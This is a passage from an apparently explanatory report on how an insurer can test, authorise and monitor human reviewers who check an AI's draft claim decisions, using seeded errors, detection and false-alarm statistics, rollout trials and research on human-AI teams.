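Errors are easiest to find through complaints and appeals, but customers seldom complain about being overpaid, and some never discover that a refusal was wrong. So the insurer also rechecks a random sample of 1,000 past drafts from scratch. If it finds 20 errors, its best estimate of the error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2% to 3.1%.

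An error rate of 2% is plausible for this kind of work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on AI-written clinical summaries in which 1.47% of cases contained invented material and 3.45% left something out. Writing summaries is a different task from deciding claims, so these figures can't replace the insurer's own count.

The test should include omissions because they leave a checker nothing on the page to object to. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. People may not have the same weakness, but the test can't show whether they do unless it includes omissions.

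Twenty real errors are too few for a full test, so staff write more that follow the same patterns. For an experiment with an AI reviewer, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted five kinds of wrong figure in financial briefs, and each kind has an equivalent in insurance. The last row of the table adds an omission.

| Kind of error | Example in a draft decision |
|---|---|
| Out-of-date figure | Applies last year's limit for dental treatment |
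| Total for the wrong period | Counts the year's costs so far as one month's |
| Somebody else's figure | Uses another family member's deductible |
| Transposed digits | Pays $540 instead of $450 |
| Calculation from the wrong amount | Pays 80% of the amount billed instead of 80% of the amount allowed |
| Omission | Leaves out a second invoice that the customer attached |

The mix of seeded errors should roughly match the mix of real errors the recheck found. If a third of the real errors were omissions, about a third of the seeded ones should be too.

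### Setting the required detection rate

Suppose the reviewers catch 80% of errors and wrongly reject 5% of correct drafts. In a month, their work looks like this:

| | Reviewers reject | Reviewers approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft is wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Draft is correct | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The review cuts the number of wrong decisions that reach customers from 200 to 40. But only 160 of the 650 rejections, about a quarter, are justified. A share this low is normal when errors are rare, even with fairly careful reviewers. The insurer should explain this to reviewers, because someone who learns that three of her last four rejections were mistaken may decide to reject less often.

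The 80% comes from a limit on harm. In this example, management decides that it can accept, and put right through appeals, at most 40 wrong decisions a month. The AI makes 200 errors a month, so reviewers must catch 160. If the AI's error rate doubled to 4%, they would have to catch 360 out of 400, or 90%, to stay within the limit. The insurer could instead choose to improve the AI.

A reviewer can have a high average catch rate and still miss the most serious errors. If five of the errors in a test are drafts that wrongly refuse urgent treatment and she catches all five, the insurer can be 95% confident only that she catches more than about 55% of such errors. It therefore has a second person review every draft that refuses urgent treatment, rather than rely on her test score.

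### Telling good drafts from bad ones

A reviewer can raise her detection rate by getting better at recognising errors or by rejecting more outputs. Signal detection theory distinguishes between the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

Imagine that every draft gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong drafts seem more suspicious on average, but the impressions overlap, since some errors look ordinary and some correct drafts look strange. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) gives the formula:

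d′ = Z(detection rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Z is 0.84 for 80% and −1.64 for 5%, and subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of about 2.5. Someone who rejected good and bad drafts equally often would have a d′ of 0.

The criterion, c, describes how much evidence she wants before rejecting a draft. In the convention *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses for AI overseers, a negative value means she leans towards rejecting. The three reviewers below are equally good at telling right drafts from wrong ones, with a d′ of about 2.5, and differ only in their criterion. The counts assume that each reviewed all 10,000 drafts.

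| Reviewer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | c | Errors caught | Correct drafts rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 50% | 0.6% | 1.2 | 100 | About 60 | About 60% |
| Middling | 80% | 5% | 0.4 | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Suspicious | 95% | 20% | −0.4 | 190 | 1,960 | 9% |

The reluctant reviewer needs to know that the insurer would rather have more rejections. A course on spotting errors would be the wrong remedy, because she can already recognise many of the errors she approves. Overall accuracy would hide her reluctance to reject, since she judges more drafts correctly than either of the other two reviewers. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that studies of accuracy and reliance do not show whether a decision aid's design changes how much evidence people want before they decide.

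Sensitivity (d′) is useful for diagnosis but makes a poor pass mark for a short test. If a reviewer catches every error, the Z-score of her detection rate is infinite, and the usual correction replaces the perfect score with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of errors. Fourteen out of 14 then counts as 96.4% and 22 out of 22 as 97.7%, so her d′ depends partly on the length of the test. The pass mark below uses the detection and false-alarm rates separately.

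### Building the cases

Each test file is a copy of an old claim with the customer's details changed. Some files contain a draft that the AI got wrong, while in others staff have put an error into a correct draft. No file has more than one error, so finding an easy error can't hide that the operator missed a hard one.

Altering a file can leave signs that it was changed. Riz à Porta and colleagues found this problem with some of the fictional weapons in airport X-ray images, and in an insurance file the payment total might no longer match the letter. A few experienced reviewers from another office test the files and report anything that looks artificial. The designers also drop errors that everyone catches, unless those errors are common in real work. They recheck errors that no one catches, since the answer key may be wrong.

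Correct drafts need as much care as the flawed ones. Some should look suspicious, for example because they involve an unusually large but legitimate hospital bill. If every correct draft looks ordinary, a reviewer can avoid false alarms by rejecting only the drafts that stand out.

### How many errors the test needs

The insurer wants to avoid authorising anyone who catches less than 80% of errors. It therefore sets the pass mark so that a reviewer who catches exactly 80% has less than a 5% chance of passing by luck. Statisticians would say that a pass shows a detection rate of at least 80% "with 95% confidence".

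If she must catch every error, her chance of passing is 0.8 raised to the number of errors. With 13 errors it is 5.5%, which is slightly too high. With 14 it is 4.4%, so the shortest possible test has 14 errors and requires her to catch them all.

Requiring reviewers to catch all 14 errors is harsh on good ones. Someone who catches 95% of errors has a 0.95¹⁴ chance of catching all 14, or about 49%, so about half of such reviewers would fail. If the test allows one miss, it needs 22 errors to keep the chance of a lucky pass low. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors then has a 0.7% chance of catching all 22 and a 4.1% chance of catching exactly 21, for a total of 4.8%. The 95% reviewer's chance of passing rises to 70%.

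| Pass mark | Chance of passing if she catches 80% | If she catches 90% | If she catches 95% | Files needed if 2% contain errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 14 | 4.4% | 23% | 49% | 700 |
| 21 of 22 | 4.8% | 34% | 70% | 1,100 |
| 28 of 30 | 4.4% | 41% | 81% | 1,500 |
| 34 of 37 | 4.5% | 49% | 89% | 1,850 |

All four pass marks protect customers about equally well. The longer tests mainly reduce the chance that a good reviewer fails through bad luck, but they take more working time. To meet a higher standard, such as showing a detection rate of at least 90%, a reviewer would have to catch 29 out of 29. A reviewer whose true detection rate is 95% would manage this only 23% of the time.

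The pass mark in this example is 21 of 22. A reviewer who catches 20 has an observed rate of 91% and still fails. Her manager should tell her that she failed because the insurer could not show that her true rate is above 80%, not because it showed that her rate is below 80%.

The calculation assumes that she is equally likely to catch each error and that catching one doesn't affect her chance of catching another. Real errors differ in difficulty, and a reviewer who doesn't know about annual limits may miss every error that involves one. Her result therefore applies only to the mix of errors in this test, and the insurer should look at which errors she missed as well as how many.

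### A separate limit for false alarms

Having to name the problem stops a reviewer from passing by rejecting every file. But an overly suspicious reviewer could still pass while giving her senior colleague many needless rechecks and delaying payments to customers, so the test needs a separate limit on false alarms.

The full test has 220 files, 198 of them correct. The reviewer may wrongly reject at most 12 of the correct files. A reviewer whose true false-alarm rate is 10% would stay within this limit about 3.5% of the time, and one with a 5% rate would do so about 81% of the time.

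A reviewer who catches 95% of errors with a 5% false alarm rate would meet both limits about 56% of the time (0.70 × 0.81), assuming the two results are independent, so the insurer must plan for second attempts. Retakes also give weak reviewers another chance to pass by luck. Someone who catches 80% of errors has about a 9% chance of meeting the detection limit in two attempts and 14% in three. This insurer allows two attempts, with coaching in between and a fresh set of files for the second.

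### Why the test contains too many errors

At the real error rate of 2%, a test with 22 errors would require 1,100 files and take each reviewer about 92 hours. Even the 14-error test would take 58 hours. If 10% of the files contain errors, the 22-error test requires only 220 files and takes about 18 hours, which the insurer can spread over a week.

This denser seeding will probably make the test overstate her accuracy at work because of the prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rarer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that in the laboratory experiment by Wolfe's group, people missed 16% of targets when 10% of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did. If misses nearly doubled in the same way for a reviewer who caught 90% of errors in the test, she would catch only about 81% at work.

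The effect also occurs outside the laboratory, though the size of the drop is uncertain for insurance files because they are not X-ray images. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers there than six radiologists did when they reviewed the same cases in one set, half of which showed cancer.

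The 220-file test can therefore screen out reviewers who miss too much even under favourable conditions. To find out what the others catch under normal conditions, the insurer has to seed errors into their daily work, as Evans and colleagues did.

### Authorisation, with coaching first

Nobody can fail the first round. All eight reviewers take the test, see which errors they missed and discuss them with a coach, while their managers see only the results for the whole team. This gives the insurer a chance to correct its own mistakes. If seven of the eight miss the same out-of-date limit, the screen probably hides the policy's date, and changing the screen would fix that better than retraining seven people.

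From the second round, a reviewer who passes receives an authorisation that names her, the version of the AI and the types of claim she may review. The authorisation lasts at most twelve months. A reviewer who fails can keep working, but a colleague checks her approvals before they go out. After a second failure, she moves to other work for three months before she can try again. The insurer already examines new staff on its policies, so this test does not repeat that.

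### Seeded errors in daily work

After authorisation, each reviewer receives one test file for every 100 real ones, as in airport threat image projection. That is about 12 test files a month, or roughly an hour of extra work. The test files raise the share of wrong drafts she sees from 2% to about 3%, which should disturb her normal habits much less than the 10% in the formal test. After she decides on a test file, the software shows her that it was a test and what the error was.

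AESIA advises against forced errors in live operation because they could cause real ones. The insurer departs from that advice but takes precautions. It never alters a live claim. Every test file describes a fictional customer with no bank account or postal address, and the payment and mailing systems each reject any file on the test list. Every evening, a staff member compares that list with the day's outgoing payments and letters. If a test file gets through, the insurer stops seeding until it has found the cause.

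Rechecking real approvals would be a much slower way to measure what reviewers miss. If 40 of 9,350 approved drafts are wrong, an auditor has to recheck about 230, on average, to find one error. False alarms can easily be measured from real work, though, because the senior colleague already decides whether each rejection was justified.

One month's results are weak evidence about any one reviewer. A reviewer who catches 95% of errors will miss at least two out of 12 in about 12% of months, and has a 78% chance of at least one such month in a year. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining results over time for this reason. The insurer looks at blocks of 50 errors, which take about four months to collect, and offers coaching to anyone who misses seven or more. About 90% of reviewers with a true catch rate of 80% would miss that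 many, compared with about 1% of those with a rate of 95%.

Blocks of 50 items are still too small to distinguish a reviewer at 88% from one at 92%, so the insurer should not use them to rank staff or set bonuses. Buser and colleagues needed about twice as many items per person to compare airport screeners.

Knowing which of a reviewer's rates fell helps the coach choose a remedy. If her detection and false-alarm rates both fell, she has probably become more reluctant to reject, and shorter sessions or more frequent test files may help. If she catches fewer errors but her false-alarm rate is unchanged, she has become worse at recognising errors. She may need practice, or the AI may have started making a kind of mistake she has not seen before.

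### Keeping the files secret and fresh

Reviewers who sit together will talk about a memorable test file, so the insurer keeps about 200 seeded errors, gives colleagues different ones in the same month and replaces at least a quarter each year. It also compares results on old and new files, because reviewers who catch 95% of the old errors but 80% of the new ones probably recognize the old files.

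Secrecy also matters for security. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight arrangements can themselves be attacked. A dishonest reviewer who could recognise test files might catch every one and still approve a friend's inflated claims.

### When an authorisation expires

Several events can make a reviewer's result out of date.

| Event | What happens to her authorisation | How she renews it |
|---|---|---|
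| Twelve months pass | It expires | Full test |
| An update changes more than 1% of decisions on 1,000 old claims | It does not cover the new version | Full test with errors from the new version |
| She is away for one to three months | The insurer suspends it | Briefing on changes and a practice set with feedback |
| She is away for more than three months | It expires | Full test |
| She moves to another type of claim | It does not cover the new work | Training, then a test on those claims |
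| The AI's error rate rises so far that 80% is no longer enough | The insurer suspends it for the whole team | A stricter test, or no use of the AI until its provider has fixed it |

The rule on updates is the hardest to apply because nobody knows at first what errors a new version makes. The insurer has to run the new version on past claims and recheck a sample of 1,000 drafts before it can write a fair test. Meanwhile, reviewers keep using the old version. If the provider withdraws the old version immediately, a second person has to check every approval until the new test is ready.

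Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe how often to retest, including after updates and staff changes, as an unsolved problem. In this example, rechecking 1,000 drafts at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, and testing eight reviewers takes another 147. Doing both after each of twelve updates a year would take almost 3,800 hours, more than a third of the time the team spends reviewing. The insurer would do better to accept two or three larger updates a year, with an exception for urgent repairs.

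### Who runs the test, and what it costs

A risk committee that includes someone who represents customers decides which errors count as harmful and sets the required rates. The head of claims should not set the standard alone, because her targets depend on fast decisions. Two employees outside the claims department hold the answer key and run the test. A reviewer who thinks the key is wrong can appeal to the three senior staff who agreed on it.

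Once a year an outside auditor judges a sample of test files without seeing the key, then compares her answers with the key. She also checks the log of seeded files and whether anyone lowered the pass mark when the team was short of staff. Public regulators with the power to do so could run the same checks. The Oklahoma bill, for example, would let the state's insurance commissioner inspect insurers' use of AI in these reviews at any time.

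An auditor needs only a checklist to find out whether the reject button works and whether reviewers have five minutes per file. Langer and colleagues suggest turning to empirical tests when a checklist does not give clear enough results, since such tests take far more expertise and staff time. This insurer needs both, because a checklist can't show how many errors a reviewer catches.

The first year's staff time might look like this:

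| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck past drafts to find real errors | 1,000 × 10 minutes | 167 |
| Write and agree seeded errors | 200 × 1 hour | 200 |
| Agree correct files for two versions of the test | 396 × 10 minutes | 66 |
| Test all reviewers | 8 × 220 files × 5 minutes | 147 |
| Second attempts for half of them | 4 × 220 files × 5 minutes | 73 |
| Review test files during daily work | 8 × 150 files × 5 minutes | 100 |
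| Feedback and coaching | 8 × 12 hours | 96 |
| Total | | 849 |

The team spends about 10,000 hours a year reviewing, so the test adds around 8.5%, or roughly half of one full-time job. Software, the auditor's fee and retests after updates would be extra.

The test would take up a larger share of reviewing time at a small insurer. The work in the first three rows of the table takes 433 hours whether the insurer has eight reviewers or two. With two reviewers, the total would be about 540 hours, more than a fifth of their reviewing time. Small insurers could share a collection of test files, or the AI's provider could supply one, but each insurer would still have to adapt the files to its own policies.

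If the tests and coaching raised the team's detection rate from 70% to 80%, reviewers would stop 20 more wrong decisions a month, or 240 a year. The program would take about three and a half hours of staff time for each additional wrong decision stopped, which seems reasonable for preventing a wrongly refused operation but excessive for preventing a $60 overpayment. The insurer can't know beforehand whether detection will improve that much, or at all.

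## How to find out whether a readiness framework works

If all eight of the insurer's reviewers pass their test, that does not show that the framework has helped customers. The reviewers may have passed by luck, they may catch fewer errors on an ordinary day, or they may have been just as careful before the test. An evaluation therefore has to establish whether repeated tests and different assessors give the same results (reliability), whether scores predict the errors a reviewer catches at work (predictive validity), and whether adopting the framework reduces harm (effect).

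### Would she get the same result again?

The insurer can check reliability by giving reviewers two versions of the test a few weeks apart, with no coaching in between. Some results will differ because a short test involves luck. A reviewer who catches 95% of errors has a 70% chance of finding at least 21 of 22, so her chance of passing both versions or failing both is only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). On the longer test, which requires 34 of 37, that chance is about 80%. If many reviewers pass one version and fail the other, the insurer should lengthen the test before concluding that their skill varies from week to week.

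Assessors can also disagree about whether a reviewer named the problem correctly, which she must do to get credit. Suppose two assessors separately grade 100 answers. Each gives credit for 80, and they agree on 90. If each had given credit to 80 answers at random, they would have agreed on about 68. They therefore agreed on 22 more answers than expected by chance, out of a possible 32, which gives a kappa of 0.69. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) warns that assessments of human readiness can be subjective, and comparing the assessors' grades measures how subjective a particular assessment is. The insurer can also use the ten disputed answers to find where its grading instructions are vague.

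### Do the scores predict her work?

A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. To check the test's predictive validity, the insurer compares each reviewer's score with the share of errors she misses over the following months. The test identifies people who need help if the better-scoring half go on to miss 8% of errors and the others miss 20%, but not if both halves miss 14%. Buser and colleagues compared airport screeners' records with covert tests in this way.

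The comparison can mislead if only reviewers who pass go on working alone, because nobody learns how those who failed would have done. The insurer's first round avoids this problem because nobody can fail it. Coaching can also distort the comparison. If the weakest reviewers get coaching and catch up, their scores will seem to have predicted nothing, even though the framework worked. The insurer should therefore measure everyone's work for a few months before coaching starts.

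The measure of job performance also has to differ from the test. A reviewer who has learned to recognise how staff write seeded errors will do well on both the test and the seeded errors in her daily queue, so the comparison must include real errors. Eight reviewers are too few, since one unusual person could create or hide a relationship between test scores and job performance, so several insurers would have to pool their results.

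### Does the framework reduce harm?

A test may predict reviewers' work well without improving it. The reviewers may already have been good, or managers may respond to good results by allowing less time per file. To measure the effect, a larger insurer with twelve claims offices could introduce the framework in stages, drawing lots to decide which offices start first. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial.

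| Offices | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four drawn first | Usual review | Framework | Framework | Framework |
| Four drawn second | Usual review | Usual review | Framework | Framework |
| Four drawn last | Usual review | Usual review | Usual review | Framework |

In months 4 to 6, four offices with tested reviewers work alongside eight with untested ones. If the AI's provider improves the software in month 5, all twelve offices benefit, so the insurer won't mistake the improvement for an effect of the framework. The Polish colonoscopy study compared the same centres before and after, so it could not rule out such coincidences. Drawing lots for the order stops the keenest managers from going first and making the framework look better than it is.

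The design has weaknesses. By month 10 every office has the framework, so the trial provides little evidence about whether a benefit lasts. With only twelve offices, several good ones could land in the same group by chance. Reviewers who transfer between offices also take their working habits with them.

Before the trial starts, the insurer should publish its main outcome, which here is the number of harmful wrong decisions that reach customers per 10,000 claims. It should also count the correct drafts that reviewers reject and the days customers wait, because a framework could reduce errors by making reviewers slow and suspicious. The pass rate is not an outcome, and complaints are a poor one because a clearer refusal letter may prompt more of them.

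### Finding errors that nobody noticed

To count wrong decisions, the insurer needs to find the ones that both the AI and the reviewer missed. It can do this by blind re-review, in which a specialist from another office decides a random sample of claims from scratch. She doesn't see the AI's draft or the final decision, and doesn't know whether the office that handled each claim has adopted the framework.

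Because errors are rare, even a few mistakes by the specialists can distort the error count. In the earlier example, 40 wrong decisions per 10,000 reached customers. If specialists wrongly faulted 0.5% of the correct decisions, they would add about 50 false errors to the 40 real ones. Two more specialists should therefore judge every apparent error, with ordinary files mixed in so that they can't tell which ones are in dispute.

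The sample also has to be large. Suppose the framework raises detection from 70% to 80%, which cuts wrong decisions from 60 to 40 per 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the insurer would need to recheck about 19,500 decisions made with the framework and as many made without it. At ten minutes each, this would take 6,500 hours. The insurer can save time by rechecking a larger share of the files where errors are likely, such as those with several invoices, and a smaller share of the rest. If it rechecks only one in ten of the simpler files, each error it finds there counts as ten.

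Measuring the detection of seeded errors requires a much smaller sample. About 290 seeded errors in each condition would be enough to tell a detection rate of 70% from one of 80%, though the trial would need more of both kinds of evidence to allow for similarities between reviewers in the same office. Every office, tested or not, should receive the same new seeded errors. Reviewers should get no feedback on them, because it would train those in offices still waiting to be tested.

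### Would the AI do better alone?

The same re-review can show how well the AI would have done without review. The insurer keeps each original draft and compares it with the specialist's decision, so no customer has to receive an unreviewed draft. To measure how well reviewers do without the AI, the insurer also has them decide a small random sample of claims without seeing a draft.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone (Hedges' g of 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

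| Results included | Combination against the better of human or AI alone (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | 0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Human better than AI | 0.46 |
| AI better than human | −0.54 |

One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people advised by the AI 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people advised by the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues' hypothesis, which fits both results, is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

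These experiments are old by the standards of AI, and few of them used generative systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, synthesized 420 papers, all on generative AI. Human-AI combinations again beat people alone (0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combinations again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only about 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The overall pattern is more credible because the team's earlier synthesis, done by hand, found it in almost entirely different studies.

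The 2024 analysis does not show that trained operators make AI worse, because most of the people in its studies had no preparation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind that analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback. Combinations of people and AI did somewhat better in those ten, especially where the AI also explained its advice, but the evidence is tentative, and none of the studies directly compared people with and without feedback. Most people in the pooled results were therefore closer to the untested reviewers in the trial than to the tested ones.

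For the insurer, the comparison would reveal harm that detection rates don't measure. If no senior colleague settled the rejections and each needless one led to a wrong decision, customers would receive 530 wrong decisions a month (40 missed errors plus 490 needless rejections), compared with 200 if nobody checked the AI.

An insurer may have reason to keep human review even if its reviewers do worse than the AI alone. The law may require a person, or customers may be entitled to someone who will listen to them. The insurer should then judge the framework by whether tested reviewers do better than untested ones, and treat the extra errors tested reviewers make, compared with the AI alone, as the downside of keeping a person involved.

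### What researchers have proposed, and what they have tried

*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes four groups of measures for people who work with AI. The measures require a record of the person's first decision, the AI's advice, the final decision and the right answer. Suppose a reviewer decides 100 claims before she sees the AI's drafts, then decides them again after seeing the drafts. Her first decisions are right on 85 claims, the AI is right on 90, and her final decisions are right on 93.

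| Group of measures | Example | Reviewer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: what happened? | Final decision wrong although she or the AI had been right | 4 of 100 claims |
| Reliance: how did she use the AI? | Wrong drafts she accepted | 4 of 10 |
| Safety: what went wrong? | Right at first, wrong after seeing the draft | 1 of 100 claims |
| Learning: what changes over time? | Share of correct drafts accepted minus share of wrong drafts accepted | 97% − 40% = 57 points, to repeat after the next update |

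The measures show two problems that a coach would need to work on, even though her final accuracy of 93% would look good by itself. She accepts four in ten of the AI's errors, and in three of the four avoidable mistakes, she kept her own wrong answer when the AI was right.

Lee did not test these measures or set pass marks, and he lists when a user becomes "AI-ready" as an open question. Where the right answer is expensive to establish, he suggests sampling cases or using indirect signals, such as how often people escalate cases. Indirect signals are risky because escalations fall both when the AI improves and when reviewers stop checking its work.

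Recording a first decision would change how the insurer's reviewers work, since they normally see the draft straight away. Researchers increasingly accept this drawback. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports that recent studies now typically ask for a decision both before and after the advice, because many measures of reliance need both. Campagner (2026) applied measures of reliance and influence to four medical studies, with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions, and found differences in how appropriately clinicians relied on the AI. Such measures can therefore be calculated from real data, but showing that they predict a clinician's later performance would require following up on her work.

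The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre's framework evaluates a whole system design instead of individual operators. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) describe it in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* as a cycle of seven steps. Assessors define their criteria, describe how people and machines work together, list what can vary or go wrong, and build critical scenarios from that list. They then rate the design as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable in up to ten areas, including safety, human factors and liability, and weigh the ratings together. If a rating is too uncertain, they improve the method and assess that area again. The framework uses Human Readiness Levels to track a design's maturity. It excludes generative AI and systems that keep learning in use.

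Stroeve and colleagues applied it to a prototype that suggests the order in which aircraft should use the single runway at Alicante airport in Spain. Licensed tower controllers had tried the prototype in a realistic simulator, but the airport has not put it into operation. If an aircraft approaches too fast, the software may move it ahead of a waiting departure. The controller accepts the new order by following it. If she does nothing, the display stops blinking after ten seconds and keeps the new order. She still has to clear each aircraft herself, but for a while the record does not distinguish a controller who missed the change from one who agreed with it. A count of accepted suggestions would therefore be a poor measure of how carefully she checks them.

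The researchers call this application a first step towards empirical validation and describe its insights as qualitative. It shows that a team can work through the framework on a realistic prototype. Showing that the framework makes systems safer would require comparing designs that went through it with similar designs that did not.

### Training to the test, excuses and punishment

Reviewers may learn to pass the test instead of learning to do the job. Some practice for the test is harmless, since working on realistic errors is also good training. The staggered rollout can show whether reviewers are getting better at the job or only at the test. If detection of familiar seeded errors rises from 70% to 90% while wrong decisions stay at 60 per 10,000, reviewers have mostly learned to pass the test.

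A more serious worry is that people will use a certificate to excuse a bad system, as Green argues they use oversight policies. Better tests alone don't prevent this, and a respected certificate might even make the excuse more persuasive. A regulator could limit the AI's own error rate, however good the reviewers are, and require companies to publish how many wrong decisions remain after review. An authorisation would then be evidence only about the reviewer, not about whether the system was fit to use.

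Employers may also use scores to punish people. The insurer can keep individual results away from managers during the first round, but the test still has consequences, because a second failure takes a reviewer off her job. Punishing reviewers for every missed error would also encourage them to reject anything doubtful. Aviation's "just culture" principle protects staff who make honest mistakes. Stroeve and colleagues want it to cover people who made a reasonable judgment about whether to follow an AI's advice. An employer could write that protection into its agreement with staff before the first test.

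### Who can afford the evidence?

The test takes about 8.5% of the insurer's reviewing time, and a trial with thousands of blind re-reviews would take far more. No small company could run a trial that large, and few would need to, because an industry association or regulator could run one for a common type of system. Companies that adopt the same framework could then check a modest sample of their own decisions. The results would apply less well to a company with a different AI or much heavier workloads.

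*Rethinking Technological Readiness* notes that people often can't become fully ready until the AI is close to deployment, because they need the actual system or a realistic simulator to train on. By then, the company has paid for the system and wants to use it, so accepting a bad readiness result is expensive. Where errors do little harm, the money may be better spent on improving the AI than on operator readiness.

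### Systems too fast or too capable to check

Financial regulators raised a more basic doubt in 2026. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, considered retaining overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. In June, the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that it is "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything done by AI agents that trade and make payments. She raised the possibility of market-wide safeguards, such as switches that stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described a potential shift in the position of the Bank, which had for years called existing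 rules sufficient.

Other regulators still want people involved. In The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, an official of the European Banking Authority calls for human checks at numerous points in a chain of AI processes, not just at the end. In October, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published observations on good practice that included human oversight among the controls it expects, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). These positions are compatible with Breeden's doubt, which was about human approval of every action.

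She is clearly right on that narrower point. If an agent makes 20 payments a second and each check takes five seconds, the company would need 100 people checking at once. Training can't change this, but the company can give the operator a different job. The operator could approve the agent's spending limits in advance, watch the totals and stop the agent when something looks wrong. A readiness test for that job might have the agent gradually start paying some suppliers twice. The examiner would measure how much the agent had paid out before the operator stopped it, and how often she stopped it without good reason.

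The system's capability is a harder problem than its speed. An operator can sometimes check work she could not have done herself. For example, a reviewer who could not have written the claims software may notice that it ignored an annual limit. Examiners can also plant an error that experts would struggle to find but would recognise when shown it. But if experts can't agree on the right answer even after studying a case, nobody can write an answer key, and no test can show that an operator catches the system's errors. The company can still test whether she notices when the system exceeds its permissions, but it has no basis for telling customers that she checks the system's judgment.
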